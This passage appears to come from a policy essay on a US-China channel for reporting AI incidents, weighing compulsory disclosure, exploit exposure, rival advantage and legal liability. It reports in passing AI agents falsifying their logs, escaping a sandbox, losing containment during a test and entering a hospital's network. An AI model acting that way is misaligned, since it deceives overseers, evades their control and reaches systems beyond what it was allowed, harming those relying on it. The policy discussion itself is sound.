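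Sharing can also help developers correct failures they missed in their own tests. For example, a laboratory in Shanghai that heard how OpenAI's agents had falsified their logs could search its own records for the same behavior. Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should be compulsory because developers usually see the danger first and have the least incentive to disclose it. Voluntary disclosure is especially rare in China. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 AI companies and found that 60% of the American ones published detailed information on novel risks, while none of the Chinese ones did. The review measured only publication, so it does not show what Chinese companies tell their government privately.

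The most immediate objection is that a report can expose a flaw before anyone has fixed it. A description of how an agent escaped its sandbox might help a criminal or an intelligence agency attack the same software. Xiyue would divide the information by purpose. The public would learn that an investigation was under way, but only people who needed the details of the exploit to evaluate or fix the problem would receive them. This works well for urgent warnings, since a company can replace its passwords without knowing which flaw the agent used, but less well for learning from the failure, which often depends on the technical details.

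Sharing could also help a rival. A report that an unreleased model had defeated strong defences would reveal what that model could do, and might prompt a competitor to work on the same ability. Elmgren and Koh would limit notices to technical facts about the incident and avoid giving either side an advantage over the other. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the facts that make an intrusion alarming are often facts about the model's abilities. The remaining risk seems acceptable when an intrusion has already reached a foreign network, since the victim may have much of the evidence anyway.

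Some American critics doubt that China would give much in return. Kimmel says they think Beijing can use long negotiations to avoid change, and that the two governments may mean different things by terms such as "secure and controllable". He replies that these are reasons to choose narrow topics where both countries face the same danger. Runaway agents are a reasonable candidate, since a Chinese developer could lose control of a test as OpenAI did. Negotiators could test China's willingness to cooperate at little risk by starting with incidents that are already public.

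The hardest problem is that companies may write less candid reports if foreign officials can read them. CIRCIA's limits on using reports for enforcement would not bind China. If an American developer admitted through the channel that its agents had entered a Chinese hospital's network, it could give China evidence to use against it under Article 77 of the Cybersecurity Law. A Chinese developer that made a similar admission to U.S. officials could face lawsuits in the United States.

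The two governments could reduce this risk by promising not to use notices from the channel to punish the organisation that supplied them. Aviation offers a partial precedent, because international rules direct accident investigators to find causes without assigning blame. Victims could still bring claims based on other evidence. Neither government included such a promise in its September statement.
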